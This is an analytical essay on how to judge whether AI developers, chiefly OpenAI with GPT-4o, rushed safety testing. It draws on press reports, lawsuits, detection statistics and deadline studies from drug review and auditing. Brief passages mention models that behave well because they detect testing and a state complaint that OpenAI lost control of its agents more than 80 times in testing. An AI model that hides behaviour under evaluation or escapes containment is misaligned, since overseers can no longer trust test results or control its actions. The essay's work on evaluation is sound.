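The company's reply is often the most useful check on a report that testing was rushed. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI conceded that the tests took a week and disputed only whether that was enough, so their length is about as certain as a press report can make it. In 2025 it conceded that testing took less time than before, but gave no figures. Sometimes a company denies the fact itself, as when the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and OpenAI replied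 that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Without further evidence, a reader should leave such a dispute open.

A company that describes its testing with a general word such as "extensive" is neither admitting nor denying that it rushed, because it could honestly call a week of intense work extensive. Held used the word about GPT-4o, and OpenAI used it again in February 2025 about its evaluations of GPT-4.5.

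Silence from testers is hard to interpret. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks. People under such agreements may keep quiet about both bad tests and good ones, and a satisfied tester has little reason to speak to the press. Outside evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, so a public complaint from one of them, even a mild one like METR's about o3, probably deserves more weight than its tone suggests.

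### What the lawsuits add

Many lawsuits against OpenAI now allege that it compressed the testing of GPT-4o. One of the best known comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". The family's case is stronger if the testing was short.

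Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports". It then quotes the remarks about the party and the failed process, which come from the Post. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking down the lawsuit against OpenAI over teen's suicide* also attributes the party remarks to the Post. The complaint therefore repeats the Post's story about the length of the tests and adds no new witness to it.

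Other plaintiffs used the same passage. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) states as fact that the evaluation took one week. It cites Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* for the remark about the party, which Futurism had taken from the Post. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the similar *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from two private suits in June 2026, also use the passage.

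The later complaints give the anonymous speaker more authority than the Post did. The Post described the speaker as one of three "people familiar with the matter" and didn't say that this person worked at OpenAI, though they may well have. In the Raine and Florida complaints the speaker is an employee, and in the Carrier complaint the employee "admitted" the failure.

Edelson's complaint goes further than the Post in three places. It alleges that OpenAI had planned months of testing, that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida's complaint makes much the same claims. If true, they matter a great deal, because they would show that OpenAI's own experts thought the tests needed longer. But neither complaint names a source for them. Both make such allegations "upon information and belief", a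 legal phrase for things the lawyers believe but don't claim to know at first hand. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025), the Raines' side said in August 2025 that it expected to submit evidence of the safety team's objections, but evidence that it only expects to submit can't yet count for much.

The number of lawsuits also adds little evidence that testing was rushed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on one day in October 2026, and their complaints accuse it of insufficient safety testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states share counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore closer to one source than to eight on this point.

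IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* attributes the claim of a single week of testing to complaints filed in November 2025. A reader of both that article and the Post's could easily think a court case had confirmed the Post's report, but the claim in the complaints appears to come from the Post.

The plaintiffs also complain mostly about how ChatGPT talks to vulnerable people, while the week of testing that the Post described was spent on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Another month of those tests would probably not have changed how the model answered a suicidal teenager. Edelson separately argues in the complaint, drawing on one of OpenAI's later system cards, that the company tested GPT-4o on single questions when it should have used long conversations. That criticism is about the choice of tests and would apply however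 long they took.

Lawsuits can still produce new evidence, because courts can make companies hand over documents and make witnesses answer under oath. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That information did not come from a newspaper, but it concerns how well OpenAI contained its models rather than how long it tested them. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages, so even a state may wait a long time for test records. For GPT-4o, the most helpful records would be the original test plan and any written requests for more time.

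### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

| | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Newer models, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | The catastrophic-risk tests took one week, and the timing was tight. | Testing took less time than before, and some tests used earlier checkpoints. |
| One side's account, with no public denial | OpenAI's team rehearsed and had a fallback version ready. | Some o3 testers had less than a week. OpenAI never reported further-trained results for o1 or o3-mini. |
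| Disputed | Whether a week was enough, and whether OpenAI cut corners. | Whether the tests became less thorough, and whether the checkpoints differed in ways that mattered. |
| Unknown | How many hours the testers worked, and what they would have added with more time. | How many testers had only days, and how much of the saving came from automation. |

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to allow more time. METR's six days with o1-preview came only two months after the Post's article, which is not encouraging, but Held was talking about the company's own process, and OpenAI may have given its staff longer. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a planned release because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), but one cancelled launch doesn't show how much time testers normally get.

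Both newspaper reports are about OpenAI, so it is hard to know whether other developers were in less of a hurry. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot and lost several prominent safety researchers in 2024, so reporters had a reason to ask and people to call. A company with fewer former employees willing to talk could rush its tests just as much without anyone hearing of it. Other developers probably face similar pressure, since Kokotajlo told the Financial Times that AI companies are "under lots of pressure to race each other".

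Some short testing windows elsewhere are on record without any leak. Anthropic, for example, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who read only newspaper stories would have missed that figure. The absence of a scandal is therefore poor evidence that a developer took its time, though it isn't evidence of haste either.

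## Estimate what the tests could have found in the time

Knowing that a test took five days helps little without some idea of what five days of testing can find. The detection probability is the chance that the tests would have exposed the hazard if the model had it. This chance is very different for a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations, an ability that appears only with the right software around the model, and a harm that takes months to develop.

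### Rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 test conversations. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is 1% here. The rule comes from assuming that the model fails with probability p each time, so the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n.

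| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance of missing a one-in-1,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |

The upper bound is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the results, and the true rate may be far lower. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the graders notice every failure. Three thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials.

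A deadline matters more when each trial takes longer. Testers can probably put 3,000 short questions to a model in an afternoon if a program grades the answers. If each trial is a long task and a person has to read the record, testers may not finish even 300 in a week.

Even 3,000 trials are very few compared with public use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

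A model may refuse two questions even though it would give a harmful answer to one once in 50 attempts and to the other once in a billion. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. They measure it for every question in a small test set and then estimate how high it would be for the worst question in a much larger set.

To do this, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. At high scores, the share S of questions that exceed a score ψ falls so that log S is close to a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend it to the score that, for example, only one question in 100,000 should exceed.

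They tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single worst question were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method, and a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

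A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much better than knowing only that no failure occurred, so the method helps when time is short. However, Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of about 1,000. At that limit, a test of 1,000 questions supports a forecast for about a million questions, far short of a billion. They also assumed that users would ask the same sorts of questions as the testers, whereas real attackers change their questions when one approach fails. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful phrase because it is quick to compute from the model's internal probabilities, which outside testers often can't see. These testers can instead ask each question many times, but the researchers needed at least a million answers for 10,000 questions when they checked their method this way.

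More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that collecting enough records to catch a failure becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer, and compares methods for producing realistic examples more efficiently. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline that samples from the model until the behaviour appears, then trains a copy on those examples. The baseline therefore can't help until sampling has produced some examples. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes several other attempts to estimate rare failures, including one that simulates real use but still has trouble measuring sufficiently rare behaviour.

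### Abilities that testers have to draw out

More trials don't help much if the testers are using the model badly. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, the model's score rose after staff adapted their scaffold, the agent software around the model. Even then, o1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested. But since a few days of adaptation had raised the score, more time might have raised it further, so METR was right not to claim an upper limit.

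METR later estimated o1-preview's time horizon, the length of task it could complete with 50% reliability, at 22 minutes, with a confidence interval of 11 to 40 minutes. The 40-minute figure is not the missing upper limit, because an interval like this mainly reflects uncertainty about the choice of tasks and doesn't account for agent software that nobody had written yet.

The choice of software can matter more than that interval suggests. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes using METR's own agent software, but at less than an hour using Codex, OpenAI's software for programming agents. The comparison is rough because the two runs used slightly different sets of tasks, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for other kinds of work. Still, testers with time for only one set-up could have reported a time horizon about a third as long as METR's higher estimate.

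Shallow elicitation also happens without a launch date. In June 2025 METR tested six already public models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. It ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model, but spent only about one working day per model on elicitation. METR acknowledged that other agent software might bring out much more capability. The number of runs alone would make the testing look more thorough than it was.

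Charnock and colleagues think that testers with one to three weeks have to rely on basic prompts and public tests, and can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. This is expert opinion, since they do not measure how many hazards short tests miss, but METR's experience with o1-preview supports it.

Some abilities take far more work to reveal than any of these tests allowed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how the researcher Carlini used Claude agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The project took weeks of agent time and a lot of supporting software. The agents would probably have failed in a five-day test with standard software.

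Testers who are short of time therefore have to choose where to look. France's national AI evaluation institute recommends working out which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests to look for signs of a problem worth pursuing, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). This is a sensible way to divide up a week, but an ability that needs elicitation may give no sign in a light test. If the testers stopped there, they were unlikely to detect the abilities that are hardest to draw out.

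### How much computing each attempt gets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. A model that runs out fails the task, and that failure counts towards a finding that the model is safe. The limit used to make little difference because most models got stuck early, but it now matters more, at least for hacking.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular in which recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An increase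 of that size could take a model past a danger threshold.

The institute later found a reason for this. The computing a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed limit on computing cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the longest hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time were about two hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. A test limited to 2.5 million tokens could not have shown that a model could complete the 20-hour attack, however many times the testers repeated it.

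Results in other subject areas were mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, giving them larger compute budgets, summaries of their earlier work and repeated chances to submit an answer. Scores in advanced mathematics and command-line computing kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally gained more. But in one medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

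Some of the gains came in tests where the model got feedback on whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It may be too generous for an ability such as weapon design, where a wrong step may not show up until much later, if at all.

METR got a different result with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. METR's tasks were mostly in software and AI research, and its connection to the model used more tokens per action than usual, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with AISI's. AISI acknowledges that METR's results may mean its own finding doesn't hold for all software tasks. Both organisations used the same method, however, giving the model more computing than seemed necessary and checking whether the score was still rising.

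A reader can make the same check if the developer publishes scores at several budgets. A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. If the score has levelled off, more computing with the same set-up would probably have found little more. METR (2026) notes that testers commonly report the score at this plateau. It also notes that a smaller fixed budget can be legitimate, because a larger one can let every model score so well that the test no longer separates them. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one of its studies for this reason, and says that the limit understates what the models can do. Such a score is useful mainly for comparing models.

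A plateau can also mean that the model is stuck on a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied AI agents that try to improve other AI models. On the hardest test, advanced school mathematics, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had used the extra computing to refine their original strategy, when they needed a different one. A tester who reads the failed attempts and suggests another approach might get further, but that takes working time as well as computing.

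Price is probably not what keeps budgets low. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt at a hacking task cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's suite would cost about $3,550 at that average. Testing more tasks and more models would cost more, but a large developer can afford it.

Calendar time is harder to add than computing power. A developer with enough computers can run hundreds of attempts at once, but a single long attempt still takes just as long. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the computing among many short attempts worked best for question-and-answer tests and worst for tests where the model had to build on its earlier actions in a computer environment. Elicitation also takes calendar time, because testers have to see how one version of their software fails before they can improve it. If each round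 takes two days, they can finish only two rounds in five days, no matter how many computers they have.

### Harms that appear only over long use

Some harms depend on how long a person has used the model. Someone may come to rely on a chatbot for company, or gradually accept a false belief that it keeps encouraging. The parents of Adam Raine, for example, allege that ChatGPT harmed their son over months of conversations. Any single exchange might look harmless to a tester.

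Adding testers doesn't solve this. Sixty people who each talk to a model for a day produce 60 days of conversation, but none of them has relied on it for two months. A program that imitates a user can produce months of messages within hours, which tests whether the model's replies get worse as a conversation grows, but not how months of use would affect a real person.

If a harm takes three months to appear, the chance of detecting it is close to zero whether testing lasts five days or 20 working days, so the shorter window is hardly worse. A developer who claims to have ruled out such a harm before release needs other evidence, such as experience with a similar model already in public use. A reader shouldn't blame the deadline if the tests missed a harm they couldn't have found in any normal testing period.

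### A simple model of detection over time

For hazards that testing can reach, a reader can get a first estimate from one formula:

d(t) = 1 − exp(−rt)

Here t is the number of days of testing, d(t) is the probability of detecting the hazard by day t, and r is the detection rate. The formula assumes that a hazard not yet found is as likely to be found on the next day as it was on any earlier day.

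Suppose 20 days of testing would detect a hazard with probability 80%. Then exp(−20r) is 0.2, so r is about 0.08, or nearly an 8% chance of detection each day. Five days of testing would detect the hazard with probability 33% and miss it two times out of three. The 33% is higher than the 20% we would get by reducing the 80% in proportion to the time.

Testers also need time to connect their software, check that the model's tools work and fix faults. If this takes the first three days of each test, the 20-day test has 17 useful days and the five-day test has two. If the 20-day probability stays at 80%, the five-day probability falls to 17%.

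| Days of testing | Probability of detection, no set-up time | Probability of detection, three days of set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 17% |
| 10 | 55% | 48% |
| 15 | 70% | 68% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

Set-up time hurts short tests most. The middle column applies to a team that has its software ready before the model arrives. A team starting from nothing may do worse than the right-hand column shows.

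The 80% is an assumption that nobody has measured for the hazards that matter most, and the answer depends heavily on it. If 20 days of testing would detect the hazard 95% of the time, five days would detect it 53% of the time, or 30% if set-up takes up some of those days. If 20 days would detect it only half the time, the five-day figures fall to 16% and 8%. It is better to try several values and keep the whole range than to pick a single figure, which would look more precise than it is.

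The formula works best for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations and testers hold 100 similar conversations a day, r is 0.1. Five days of testing then give a 39% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and 20 days give 86%. With 1,000 conversations a day, five days give a more than 99% chance. The number of days matters here only because it limits the number of trials.

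This is why t should measure working time. Two teams may each have a model for five days, but if one has ten experts and the other has two, the same value of r can't apply to both. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that staffing stays the same, so that longer access always means more expert hours, but actual test teams vary in size.

A constant rate is less realistic for abilities that need elicitation. The rate may rise as testers learn how the model fails and improve their software. It may also stay at zero until they cross some threshold, as with the simulated network attack that no model completed on fewer than 30 million tokens. In both cases, the formula overestimates what testers could find in the first five days.

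The rate can also fall, since testers usually find easy problems first. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be an easy one, which testers are sure to find on the first day, or a hard one, which takes 30 days to find on average. Five days of testing would detect it 58% of the time and 20 days 74% of the time. The gap is fairly small because both tests always find the easy kind. If the hazard is hard, five days would detect it only 15% of the time and 20 days 49% of the time. A single detection figure for "dangerous behaviour" would not show this difference, so it is safer to estimate each hazard separately.

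Testers won't find a hazard, however long they look, if they are using the wrong test or if the model behaves well because it can tell that it is being tested. The formula also assumes that enough time will reveal any hazard, so a reader who suspects either problem can multiply it by c, the chance that these tests could ever reveal the hazard. If c is one half, the chance of finding the hazard in five days falls from 33% to about 17%, and the chance in 20 days is only 40%. Running the same test for longer can't raise c, but testers might use the extra days to design a better test.

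### Were the testers still finding new faults?

A reader may avoid some of this guesswork by looking at what the testers found and when. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates how likely the next animal in a sample is to belong to a species not yet seen. Software testers use the same method with faults in place of species.

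The number of tests that revealed a fault no other test revealed, divided by the total number of tests, estimates the chance that the next test will find a new kind of fault. A fault seen exactly once was nearly missed, so if there are many of these, the testers probably missed others.

Suppose a team runs 2,000 test conversations and finds 15 kinds of fault, six of which appeared only once. The chance that the next conversation will reveal a new kind of fault is about six divided by 2,000, or 0.3%. Another 1,000 conversations would probably turn up two or three new kinds. If all 15 had appeared several times, the estimated chance would be zero and the team would have a better reason to stop.

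Faults can remain even when the Good-Turing estimate is zero. If 2,000 conversations reveal none, for example, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.15%. Good-Turing also gives every fault the same weight, so it can't show whether the next one will be trivial or catastrophic.

This estimate works only if the tests keep sampling the same kinds of conversation from the same model. But red-teamers follow promising leads and change tactics, and the developer may alter the model partway through. A new tactic can uncover faults that the old one would never have reached. A week without new findings therefore doesn't prove that nothing is left to find, as the GPT-4 tester's account of discoveries after two months suggests.

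A busy final week is more informative. If testers were still finding new kinds of fault when the window closed, they almost certainly missed some, and they probably stopped because of the deadline. This is a warning even if the developer fixed every fault they found, because those fixes don't cover the ones they missed.

Testers can choose a better stopping point by basing it on their results. AISI has released a free tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. It addresses uncertainty in scores but does not search for undiscovered faults. If a launch date still cuts testing short, the developer can at least publish how often each fault appeared and when testers first saw it, which is all a reader needs to make the check.

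## Judge whether the deadline changed how results were read

Testers can see signs of a hazard and still report a pass, because someone has to interpret those signs. Suppose tests would reveal a hazard 80% of the time, but reviewers explain away one in ten of these warnings. The chance that the hazard reaches the final report is then 72%. Extra days of testing do little to reduce this loss if the reviewers get no extra time.

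A deadline can make people more lenient even if they want the right answer. The evidence comes mostly from psychology experiments and from other fields where experts approve things under deadlines, such as drug review and auditing. It is fairly good evidence that haste leads to more mistaken approvals, but much weaker evidence of how many more.

### How honest reviewers become lenient

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told volunteers that they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each volunteer put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez told some volunteers that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and told the others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never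 changed colour. Volunteers for whom an unchanged strip meant bad news waited much longer before they accepted the result.

A pass in an AI safety test is often a negative result, meaning that the model did not do the dangerous thing. A deadline probably makes checking more uneven, because testers who don't have time to check every result are likely to check the ones that threaten the launch.

The volunteers had no deadline, so the experiment shows only that people check unwelcome results more carefully. That can be sensible. If every earlier model lacked an ability, a sudden high score is more likely to be a mistake than another low score is. But low scores can also be mistakes, and people won't find those unless they check the low scores too.

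Time pressure also has an effect that doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to find. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) ran three experiments on a total of 344 high-school students and trainee teachers. In one, participants received favourable and unfavourable information about a job applicant and predicted how well the applicant would do. Those under time pressure gave more weight to whatever came first. Kruglanski and Freund call this "epistemic freezing", in which a person settles on one view and becomes less aware of other explanations and conflicting evidence. The effect of time pressure was weaker among participants who expected others to evaluate their judgement.

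Later experiments in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* produced the same pattern. They also showed that people relied less on first impressions when a mistake would harm the person they were judging. The participants were students doing small tasks. AI evaluators have far more expertise and far more at stake, so the effect on them may well be smaller.

The first results in a capability test are more likely to be reassuring, because testers haven't yet found the set-up faults that hide a model's ability, as METR's early work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed. Testers who form their opinion in the first two days may be relying on the worst data they will have, and they are likely to read a later ambiguous score as confirming that opinion. A team whose first result was alarming might instead freeze on its alarm.

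A deadline can also shift the burden of proof. Months before a launch, people ask whether the evidence shows that the model is safe enough to release. A week before, with the date public and customers waiting, they may start to ask whether it shows enough danger to justify a delay. Incomplete tests show neither, so they stop the release under the first question and let it go ahead under the second. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard, or even noticing that the question has changed.

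### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval is the best-studied case, because doctors' later experience with a drug helps show whether reviewers were right to approve it. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

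The FDA pointed out mistakes in the team's data. Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black-box warnings, the most serious kind on a drug's label, but said the agency's records were missing a number of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

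These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so the comparison rests on about two dozen cases. Correcting a few of them cut the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. The link remained, but the original ratio had greatly overstated its strength.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the analysis to 337 drugs and showed that deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Once urgent drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate for those still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its sixth-month level.

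They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with all the others, allowing for differences in the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were about 3.3 times as high for the near-deadline group, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were almost seven times as high. Carpenter and colleagues took evidence from the FDA's advisory committees to suggest that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation, when the agency works out how to communicate a drug's risks. AI developers face similar time pressure, since they often have to settle safeguards and write the system card in the last days before launch.

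FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had answered the 2008 article, also challenged this work. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. With cleaner data and added controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no association between the timing of the review and later safety action. They suggest that reviewers may be unable to see such problems in the data available before approval, in which case more time with the same data would not have helped.

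However, only 11 of those 219 drugs left the market for safety reasons and only 30 received new boxed warnings. A study with so few cases could easily miss a moderate effect, so its null result should be read as cautiously as a pass in a short safety test.

Another group, Downing and colleagues, also found this link when they followed 222 new treatments for a median of 11.7 years, according to an abstract reprinted in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*. Treatments approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Yet treatments with a total review time under 200 days had fewer events than the rest. Those reviews may have involved easier cases or drugs with unusually clear evidence, so a short review is not necessarily a rushed one. Whether the reviewers ran out of time seems to matter more than how long the review took.

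Downing's group and Carpenter's studied some of the same drugs, so their results aren't fully independent. Overall, the evidence makes it more likely than not that deadlines led to some worse approvals, though the effect was probably smaller than first estimated.

### Reviewers with only the calendar to rush them

Reviewers may rush decisions even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and just before major holidays. The regulators have different official review targets, none of which would produce a rush at these times. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are trying to finish pending work before the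 month or year ends or a holiday begins.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The difference was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals fell in December, which suggests that workload matters. American regulators also approved more drugs in the week before Thanksgiving, and those drugs later had more reported problems. European regulators, who don't have the holiday, showed neither pattern.

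Popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them, but controlling for market size in the US data didn't remove the effect. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, and companies didn't seem to time their riskier applications to arrive at the end of the year. Still, the study can't rule out every difference between the drugs. It also didn't measure how much patients gained from them, so it doesn't show that the regulators should have been slower overall.

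Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons why haste favours approval, even though a reviewer could reject a drug application as quickly as approve it. People judge regulators by the number of drugs they approve. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Most applications also succeed, so approval is the natural default. An AI company's reviewers face similar incentives. A delayed launch upsets colleagues and customers immediately, but the reviewers may not hear for months about a hazard that the tests missed.

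### Auditors, patent examiners and radiologists

US regulators twice shortened the time larger listed companies have to file their annual reports, from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75 and then, for the largest companies, to 60. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the companies' reported earnings became less reliable, and interpreted this as a sign of poorer audits.

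The decline appeared only where the new rule had shortened the time between the end of the year and the audit report. It was larger among the smaller companies subject to the rule, and larger after the first change than after the second, perhaps because firms had adapted. In a survey, 32 retired audit partners described how hard it was to obtain and check complex valuations in the time available. But earnings quality is only an indirect measure of audit quality, because the companies' own accountants had to hurry too.

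A reader of a system card can infer from this result that a deadline does damage only if it constrains the testers. An ambitious launch date matters little if they finished a week before it, and more if they had as much to check as for the previous model but less time to do it.

An announcement can affect reviewers even if it leaves them just as much time. Some companies publish their annual earnings before the auditors have finished. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment in which audit partners and senior managers were less likely to recommend corrections after the company had released its figures. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit, involved itself in accounting questions and contacted the auditors on its own initiative. The early invitations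 to the GPT-4o launch party may have similarly made it more awkward for OpenAI's safety staff to report a bad result.

By law, a US patent examiner must grant a patent unless there is a reason to refuse it, and has about 19 hours on average to look for a reason. The patent office expects examiners to work faster after each promotion, so the most senior get roughly half as long as the most junior for the same kind of application. Frakes and Wegman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions.

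As promotions reduced the time patent examiners had for each application, they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. Frakes and Wegman compared each examiner with the same person at an earlier stage, so the result doesn't come from some examiners being stricter than others. Promotion also brings authority and experience, which makes the effect of time alone harder to isolate. Still, the study illustrates how giving reviewers less time can lead to more approvals when the burden is on them to justify a refusal.

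*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015) tested speed more directly. Five radiologists read scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The share of scans with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27%. This was a pilot study with very few readers, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger. But the radiologists had no product to launch, so speed alone was probably enough to cause the extra errors.

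### What carries over to AI testing

These studies suggest that experts who have to hurry generally miss more problems or approve more things they should have questioned. The drug evidence is disputed and every other study has weaknesses, but the studies cover different professions and use different methods, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all their results.

The effect sizes for drugs should not be applied to AI. The corrected drug figures give a ratio of three, but this does not mean that a rushed AI model is three times as likely to be dangerous. A black-box warning has no exact counterpart in AI, and the ratio depends on how often careful reviewers approve a harmful drug. Hard cases may also take longer and so end up near the deadline, which would make the deadline look more harmful than it is. In AI, deadlines could instead look less harmful than they are if developers give minor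 updates the shortest tests.

Readers also risk counting the same problem twice. A deadline for reviewing a drug doesn't shorten its clinical trials, but in AI testing the same deadline often limits both the experiments and the time to interpret them. A reader who has already lowered the detection probability because the testers ran too few trials should make a further deduction only for how the deadline affected people's reading of the results.

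Unlike FDA reviewers, many AI reviewers work for the company that wants to launch, which puts them at a disadvantage. But if a result looks odd, they can often rerun the test within hours, which no drug reviewer can do with a clinical trial. A deadline is therefore a poor excuse for not repeating a quick automated test, though it may be a fair one for not repeating a study with human experts.

Some kinds of test leave more room for leniency than others. If a program grades the answers and the developer fixed the threshold in advance, a tired reviewer can't do much to change the result. Reviewers have far more room to be lenient if the finding depends on whether experts think a model's help was "meaningful" or a failure was "representative". The problem therefore matters more as Anthropic comes to rely more on expert judgement.

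### Signs of lenient reading in a system card

A reader can't see the discussions that led to a finding, but some of their effects show up in the system card, such as a threshold that changed late. Developers usually state in the card which version of their safety framework they applied, so a reader can compare the threshold with the one in the previous card and see whether it changed after the developer had the results. There may be a good reason to change it, particularly if a test has become too easy to tell models apart. In that case the developer should say what harder test it used instead. If it didn't use one, the change removed a warning without replacing it.

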